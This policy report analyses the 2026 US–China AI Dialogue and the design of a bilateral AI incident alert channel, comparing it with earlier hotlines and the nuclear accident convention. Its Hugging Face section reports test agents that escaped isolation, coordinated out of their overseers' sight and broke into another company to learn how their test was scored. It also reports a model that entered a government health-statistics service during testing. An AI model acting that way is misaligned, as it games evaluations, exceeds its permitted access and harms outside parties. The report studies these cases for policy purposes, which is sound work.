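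Bresnick was not surprised by the result. Trump wanted to accelerate AI, while China suspected that American talk of safety was a way to keep it in second place and was confident that it could manage the near-term risks. Because neither side was willing to slow down, he thought that for now the Dialogue could at best help each country understand the other's position. This is the main answer to Prescott, since a better agreement would have required at least one president to want something different.

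Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that both have also declared how much AI matters to them in global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts told ABC News that modest steps could still lead to closer diplomatic ties as the use of AI spreads.

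The more favourable assessments rest on that possibility. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts considered the steps important because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Concordia AI found Chinese experts cautiously optimistic about the Dialogue. OpenAI had its own reason to welcome the channel, because in the week of the summit it had called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure ways to share security concerns and emerging threats.

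ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) brought together eight specialists: Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute; the economist and journalist Lizzi C. Lee; Scott Shaw, who spent 36 years at the US Commerce Department; Jennifer Choo; Simona Grano; Alvin Wang Graylin; Joan Kaufman; and Lyle J. Morris. In their introduction, the editors credited the summit with launching the AI dialogue and with new mechanisms for trade and investment, but wrote that it left many of the hardest questions unresolved, including Taiwan and technology competition.

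The critics and the optimists mostly agree on the facts but judge the outcome by different standards. Prescott compares it with the danger, and by that standard three sentences are very little. Compared with the previous two years, when the governments failed to hold a second meeting on AI, a named dialogue with a month set for it was a clear improvement. The agreement also required little of either president, which is one reason they could reach it so quickly, and it is unclear how much either would do to keep the dialogue going.

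## How the AI incident channel is meant to work

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November neither government had published any rules for using it. Each government's announcement has only one sentence about the channel. Almost everything else the public knows about it comes from American officials, mainly Bessent.

### What officials have said

Greer saw the channel as a way to know whom to call when something goes wrong. Bessent describes its purpose more broadly, as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that his talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents, and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats. He presumably wants the channel for incidents of these kinds.

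Bessent gave his fullest description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) describes it as a direct channel that either nation could use to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) points out that Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

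The words "its models" suggest that each government would warn the other about models from its own country, so Washington would report on OpenAI's and Beijing on Moonshot's. On that reading, American officials who caught a Chinese model attacking a bank in New York would be making a complaint rather than sending an alert. China's announcement does not mention this division of labour or promise that alerts would be sent quickly.

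It is also not quite clear how much the two sides have agreed on. On 3 October, a week after both governments had announced the channel, Brown reported that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. Bessent may have recorded the interview before the summit, or he may have been repeating his September proposal. He could also have meant that the leaders had agreed to have a line but officials still had to negotiate when to use it. That would explain why nobody has published any terms.

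### The terms an alert system needs

Before sending an alert, an official would need to know what counts as an incident. Bessent described the threshold in September as a situation that reaches "a national security level" and in November as a serious incident. The wording that both governments published doesn't include a threshold.

Karson and Koh propose a much narrower definition of an incident in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the think tank IAPS. It would cover a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and would handle clearly hostile acts by a government through other channels.

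Two cases from 2026 would be hard to classify. CNN reported in September that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). China had an obvious interest in knowing about this, but to tell it, the US government would have had to admit a military near miss. The case also might not have been an incident by Karson and Koh's definition, since the mistake required no large-scale response once it was discovered.

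The other case involved Kimi, Moonshot's model, which Bessent said had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Read literally, his November wording would have made China responsible for alerting the United States, even though China was the victim and an American company already had the data. Open-weight models raise a similar problem. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it in an attack, the model is still in some sense China's, but its developer and the Chinese government may not know about the attack.

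Bessent spoke of one nation alerting the other, so the sender would be a government, which would usually depend on a company to tell it what had happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. (California passed a reporting law that September, but under it companies report to a state emergency office.) American reviews of new models are voluntary, though Bessent told Axios that the government reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory presses ahead despite safety concerns. The Chinese government therefore has a legal right to be told about an accident at one of its laboratories, a right the US government may lack. Karson and Koh think reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but they would set up the channel anyway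 because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

Neither government had named an office to receive alerts. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel. For the American side, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department has run the American end of a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and the AI centre already deals with the main developers. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that assesses AI models before release. The regulator could also lead, so that alerts reached technical people sooner.

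They want civilians in charge because military contacts are especially likely to break down when relations sour. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would prefer a dedicated military hotline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. He has in mind a different emergency, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. The two countries may need both lines, because a civilian office would be the wrong place to handle that emergency and a military one would be an odd place to discuss a criminal gang's attack on a bank.

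Bessent promised prompt alerts, but "prompt" is vague. In Jiang's example, commanders might have only minutes. The EU's code of practice for AI developers gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A 24-hour limit would be far too slow in Jiang's example, but uncomfortably short for a company still working out what its model had done. The usual solution is to send a brief notice at once and details later. The EU code works roughly this way, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is over.

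The same code lists what companies must disclose, including the timeline, the harm, who suffered it, the model's role and the root cause. Neither the US nor China has published such a list for the channel. A government would probably be most reluctant to share the root cause, because the recipient could use it to reproduce the incident.

How the receiving government may use an alert is equally unsettled. It could repair its own systems, warn its banks, denounce the sender in public, impose sanctions on the company responsible, or keep quiet and exploit the weakness. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

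Neither government has said how it would find out that an alert was false or that the other had withheld one. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a September IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, comes closest to an answer. It calls for a standing body to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write the notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after each incident. A review could expose an alert that left out something important, but not an incident that one side had kept to itself.

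### Three older systems

Greer compared the AI incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomatic messages were. Until then, Soviet diplomats in Washington had given their messages to a telegraph messenger. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later said the embassy could only pray that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, as Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published on the website Lawfare. American and Soviet leaders used the line during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises.

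The hotline had no list of events that obliged anyone to use it. It carried written text, partly to give leaders time to read and think, and partly so that both governments had the same text to refer to afterwards. This design suits two leaders who each want to explain themselves, but it would be less helpful to a technical official who has to decide whether a misbehaving AI agent is worth a message.

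The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, of September 1986, is much closer to what Bessent described. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments negotiated the convention within months of the accident, and the United States and China both joined it. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government concerned must notify the affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with details such as the probable cause, the size of the release and the protective measures it has taken.

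The convention settles several points that the AI channel leaves open. Governments must report accidents even at reactors run by private companies, and each country has to name a contact point. Each government decides whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the AI channel could treat cases like that of the Chinese ship the same way. Like the AI channel, the convention has no penalty for failing to report, but other countries can measure radiation that drifts over their borders. A model that escapes from a laboratory's test environment may leave traces only on computers that the laboratory controls.

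The United States and China also have direct lines to each other, which have a poor record. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists a presidential phone link from 1998, a defence telephone link from 2008 and a cybercrime hotline from 2016. Under a 2014 understanding, the two armed forces must notify each other of major military activities, which they can do over the defence link. Otherwise, no set event triggers a call. According to Karson and Koh, a call on the defence link needs 48 hours' notice.

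In several crises China did not pick up, or took its time:

- In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days.
- In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador.
- In 2022, during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, neither the US defence secretary nor the country's top general could reach his Chinese counterpart.
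- In 2023, after a US Air Force fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call on the defence link. The Americans had thought the link was for exactly this kind of event.

The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland think China welcomed that call because it feared an American attack. After the balloon incident, China saw no comparable danger and wanted to show displeasure.

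They give three reasons for the general pattern. Chinese leaders think crisis lines make the Americans more willing to take risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, so they do not always want to calm it quickly. And officials below the top leadership cannot safely talk to a foreign government until the leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

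| System | Trigger | Message | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | None fixed; leaders decide | Written text | The text, held by both sides |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that could cross a border and affect safety | Time, place and nature, then technical details | Formal notice to affected countries or the international agency |
| US–China defence link, 2008 | Major military activities; otherwise none fixed | Phone or video call | No automatic shared text |
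| AI incident channel, as announced | "AI incidents", undefined | Not decided | Not decided |

The unanswered calls are an imperfect guide to AI alerts, because an American alert would need a reader in Beijing but not necessarily a reply. Freeman and McFarland pass on Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only line that would let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A fairly junior official could then confirm that a message had arrived without committing the leadership to anything.

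In another respect, though, AI alerts would be harder for China than answering a phone call. In those crises Beijing only had to listen to the Americans, but under Bessent's plan it would also have to volunteer bad news about Chinese models, and quickly. Officials who need the leadership's approval to answer a call are unlikely to send such news on their own authority. This supports Sam Bresnick's expectation that the mechanism would be of little use because China has difficulty sharing information, at least until someone in Beijing has standing permission to send an alert.

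### An illustration: the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates how little the announced terms require, although the channel did not exist then and neither government has said how it would have treated the case.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the events in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and believed they were isolated. The agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

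While the agents were only exchanging messages, the problem was confined to OpenAI. It was an alarming test failure, but it had harmed no one outside the company, and China had no particular claim to be told. Few governments would want an alert every time a laboratory's experiment went wrong.

When the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, they crossed from the test into another company's network. This was probably a "serious" incident involving American models, so it would fit Bessent's November description. Whether it reached a national security level, the threshold he gave in September, is less certain. China would have had a practical reason to ask about the incident, because Chinese developers distribute many of their open-weight models through Hugging Face and would want to know whether the agents had touched them.

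The US government would then have had to learn of the break-in and judge how serious it was. OpenAI might have told officials promptly, but the channel's announced terms don't require companies to report anything to their governments. Both announcements promise only to establish a channel, and Newsroom America paraphrased Bessent as saying that either nation "can" alert the other. The announced terms would therefore have allowed the US to alert Beijing as soon as the agents broke in, but would not have required it to, even if officials had been fully informed.

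In June, another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, also during internal training and testing. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The case for an alert would have been much stronger if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Officials in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to an American company's computers and assumed that Washington was behind it. An early message saying that it was an accident could have prevented a good deal of trouble, but the announced terms would not have required one in that case either.

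### Objections and replies

Some objections are about secrecy. An American alert could reveal to Chinese officials what an unreleased model can do, or expose an unpatched vulnerability. Chinese officials would have the same worry about their own systems, and their government is also reluctant to let them speak at all.

At a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed what he called "selective sharing". The two governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents that worried them, including information already public, without first negotiating detailed disclosure rules. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "piecemeal solution" to build on. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts, excluding intelligence and arguments about who was to blame.

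Chan's approach removes most of the risk of revealing sensitive information, but also much of an alert's value, since an official who has read the news would already know its contents. The approach is more useful as practice, because officials who have discussed a few public incidents would know one another and share some vocabulary before a real emergency. Karson and Koh also recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the line working.

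Mistrust is harder to design around. Karson and Koh say that Americans worry about China demanding concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They reply that neither government has much reason to use the channel as leverage if both feel roughly equally at risk, and they see signs that both are coming to feel that way. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". Bessent has drawn a similar conclusion from his own contacts, telling Axios that the Chinese had not realised how powerful their open-source models were and that the Kimi incident had helped to change their minds.

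The emergency plan is the better evidence, because the Chinese government wrote it for its own use, not for an American audience. But a government can prepare for AI accidents at home without wanting to tell a rival about them. Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should go on alongside competition. Her colleague Sun Chenghao thinks an alert system can work without strategic trust. He told Lim and Kok that it would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He thought these would help most in the first stage of a crisis, when the facts and each side's intentions are unclear.

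Godek and Elmgren point to a working precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Much would go unreported if an AI channel stopped for that long.

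The channel has no penalty for staying silent, which most supporters accept and several prefer. Karson and Koh want it to be voluntary and free of enforceable commitments, because neither government would then give the other an advantage by joining. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at Brookings whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI and replied, "The short answer is no." He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he considered standards and guidelines more realistic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding limits on either side.

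Others oppose binding terms because of what those terms might lead to. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels, since these would not hold back American developers, but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also started with talks. An obligation to report incidents is far less restrictive than a limit on warships, but an American administration that shares this suspicion is unlikely to propose penalties for a missed alert. Michael Kratsios has already said that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

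Without penalties, the channel depends on each government having its own reasons to use it. Those reasons are strong when an accident hits the other country directly, because the victim will probably notice and the government responsible will want to explain before anyone retaliates. They are much weaker for a near miss inside a laboratory or the theft of a model, which a government might hope to keep quiet. Sheehan therefore hoped only that the November meeting would produce a regular dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders or might cross them. Chan thought both were feasible.

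## What followed from October to early December 2026

### The exchange promised for November

There is no known report that the Dialogue met in November. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American version of the September text and "in November" in the Chinese one, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, so the deadline passed on November 30 at the latest. Neither government is known to have announced a postponement. Officials may have met privately, but both governments had announced the exchange in September and had little reason to hide it.

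The first sign of vagueness came on 8 October. A Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, when the Dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, which she did not name, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

Her ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024, so the answer suggests that it no longer runs the talks. The likeliest department is the Commerce Ministry. Its spokesperson had named He Lifeng and Bessent on 24 September as the two leads who held the first AI dialogue, as National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). If so, AI still belonged to the trade channel in October, which the list of summit results had left unclear. (This is a lot to infer from a spokesperson declining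 to answer.)

A Chinese account of what the November meeting was for had appeared on 2 October. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. They said time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account described three subjects on which the governments could make progress:

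- They could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share.
- They could place AI within broader exchanges between the two countries, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries.

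On the second subject, Yuyuan Tantian also wanted rules for what happens when a government fails to report. That goes further than what most American supporters of the incident channel want, which is a voluntary one. It is unclear how much of this was Beijing's negotiating position, because the account had also talked to a former OpenAI engineer, participants in unofficial US–China talks and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney thought Washington might move slowly and California could go first.

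Late on 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen, EconoTimes described the exchange as still to come that month. The summit, where Trump and Xi met on the 19th, was therefore the obvious occasion for it.

As far as is known, neither government has said that the Shenzhen meeting was the promised exchange. The best evidence that Washington might count it as such is Bessent's statement on 10 November that the meeting would "advance" the Dialogue. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that he said the Americans would hold consultations with China on "super intelligence" during APEC. He was travelling to Shenzhen himself, so a session with his Chinese counterpart would have been easy to arrange.

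But when Bessent listed the trip's achievements afterwards, he talked about what the two presidents had agreed, and the Reuters report of his interview does not mention a session of the Dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. An editor could have copied the caption from September, but it would be odd to print it if Beijing had announced five days earlier that the exchange was done.

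In September, the governments promised to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits within a standing dialogue. The presidents discussed AI in November, which on a generous reading kept that promise. But their meeting also covered trade, and it was a poor substitute for a standing dialogue, especially for grading risks or deciding how fast to send an alert.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the Dialogue's agenda at a New York dinner for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which promotes contact between the two countries. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Neither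 subject appears in the September texts.

Testing before release usually means giving a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and using the results to decide whether to release the model. An exchange of best practices would let officials compare how they design such tests and what they do when a model fails one. It would not require either government to share its results or give foreign testers access to an unreleased model.

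Both countries already have some form of review before release, so they have something to compare. But exchanging tests would carry some risk, because a detailed test for hacking ability also describes what a good hacking model can do, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

In May, Bessent had seemed to expect the United States to set the standard itself, but now he talked about an exchange. He may have become more interested in Chinese methods, or he may have been polite because the Chinese ambassador was in the room. He said only that he "expected" the exchange, and China is not known to have confirmed that testing was on the agenda.

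Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from comparing methods to discussing developers' obligations, and Trump had shown no sign of wanting that change.

Bessent said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, and that their interests and approaches would not always match. He added that, as the technology advanced, they would need to manage new kinds of risk and reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". He did not say which subjects were excluded from discussion.

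Accounts of the speech differ on how far along the Dialogue was. Newsroom America, summarising the text released by the Treasury, wrote that the United States had "begun" it at Trump's direction. Xinhua's reporters wrote that the two countries were "currently establishing" it (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). In September the White House had called it "established". The differences may only reflect translators' and editors' choices, but they are consistent with a dialogue that had a name and had met once but had not yet begun regular work.

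The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. He said making America great again and "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" could complement each other, the Associated Press reported in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026). Phoenix reported that he listed science and technology among the fields where China wanted more cooperation, but its summary of his speech does not mention the Dialogue.

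Greer and He Lifeng, the trade officials who had held the New York talks, spoke by video the week before the dinner. Greer's office said he had urged China to take "concrete actions" on its promises about farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. China complained about American restrictions on trade, Sedensky reported, citing Xinhua. Sedensky also reported that the tariff truce, which the leaders had extended in September, would expire in January.

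### The chip restrictions of 16 November

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

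Renting had been a weak point in the export controls. Restricting where chips may be shipped does not stop a Chinese developer from training a model over the internet on chips in a third country, since only data crosses the Chinese border. To prevent this, a government has to control who may use the chips as well as who may buy them. That probably means making data centre operators identify their customers, which is harder than checking a shipment because a customer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller.

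Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed" and that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence. He thought they had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he said it was "probably many years behind".

If he is right about the orders, the rules on renting may matter more than the H200 licences, since renting abroad was one way for Chinese developers to use chips better than those they could import. The rules also give those developers another reason to distil American models, because distillation saves computing power.

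The restrictions came during an argument in Washington about chips and security. Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after The New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. By 20 November Reuters was calling Huang the company's former chief executive.

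After the scandal broke, Bessent had openly disagreed with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about chip restrictions. On his return from Shenzhen, Bessent played this down, saying that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions. The disagreement matters to the Dialogue because Bessent leads it for the United States but does not control chip policy, as he had admitted in May.

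The timing would have been awkward for any US–China talks. Chip controls had soured the Geneva meeting in 2024, and Washington had kept them out of the AI discussion in September. In November it tightened them unilaterally in the week of a summit, which the two presidents still held. The restrictions could have delayed the November exchange, but no official is known to have linked the two, and the exchange had no public date even before the Commerce Department acted.

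### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit, their third meeting of the year. That day Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Neither man had changed his position much since September, but Xi now had a more convenient place to make his case. He was hosting a summit attended by many smaller economies whose governments worried about being left out of decisions on AI.

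The two positions allow some cooperation through the Dialogue, since governments can work together on safety without a global regulator. Sharing an alert about a dangerous model or comparing testing methods would give Xi at least part of what he asked for without obliging Trump to regulate anyone. Common rules would be much harder to reconcile with both positions.

There were no announcements on trade. Bessent said the leaders had a "robust discussion" of it but gave no specifics. Officials had warned before the trip that there would be no agreements on the Board of Trade.

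### The statement on military AI

Bessent announced the main AI result of the Shenzhen meeting on CNBC the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement very important and one of the major achievements of Trump's trip.

He did not make clear which military decisions would require a human. In one sentence, as AsiaOne quotes him, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target. Because he did not define "major", the other two might cover only the order that starts a campaign, after which software could pick the targets.

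China is not known to have confirmed the agreement. It may still be real, since the idea is close to Xi's own remarks about human control, and Beijing accepted a similar sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024. But the Trump administration had already reported one agreement with Xi, on the name "super intelligence", that the Chinese record did not support. Until Beijing publishes something, the military statement is best treated as Bessent's account of a conversation.

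| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | Major military actions, or any military decision made by AI |
| Role of humans | "Control" | Being "involved" |
| American source | White House readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese confirmation | In China's official summary | None known |

The Shenzhen statement covers far more than the Lima one, which required neither country to give up much. It extends to conventional forces, and armies want drones that keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. A human can't make decisions for a drone that has lost its link, so a strict promise about "any" military decision would rule out such weapons. A promise about "major" actions probably would not, which makes it the likelier meaning.

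The newer version, however, gives the human a weaker role. Someone who controls a decision can refuse or change it, while someone who is involved in it might only approve what the software recommends, perhaps in a few seconds. Humans were involved at every stage of the near miss with the Chinese ship that Biddle described, so the incident would have satisfied Bessent's rule.

The two statements also differ in how much work went into them. The Lima statement took a long negotiation, so the two presidents probably did not settle a much broader commitment in one meeting, unless their officials had been preparing a text that neither government has published. More likely, they agreed on the principle in conversation and left the rest for later. In its account of the interview, Reuters mentions "other safeguards" as part of the agreement but does not name any.

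Bessent insisted that the agreement would survive the rivalry over AI because it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, though he had earlier cited such attacks as one reason for the incident channel.

By 28 November, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be hard to check even with a published text, because an outside observer can see a missile launch but cannot tell whether an officer or a program gave the order.

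### Other international efforts, and the Miami summit

Other governments sought broader agreements in November, largely without the two leading AI powers. On 9 November six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, so two of the American companies most likely to cause or notice an incident have promised to share alerts under an agreement their own government has not joined. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing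 AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier. China's stated position is closer to Guterres's. Asked on 28 September whether the Dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, its Foreign Ministry said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Supporting the UN's role does not commit Beijing to independent oversight of its own laboratories, which would be a much bigger concession.

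Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their remaining business is mostly trade. They still have to finalise the tariff cuts agreed in September and decide what happens to the truce before January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

Neither government is known to have put the Dialogue or the incident channel on the Miami agenda. The United States, the host, had already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any talks about AI there would probably be between the two delegations. If Bessent and He Lifeng both attend, they could hold the exchange that has not yet taken place, but they will also need time to discuss the truce, as they did in New York.
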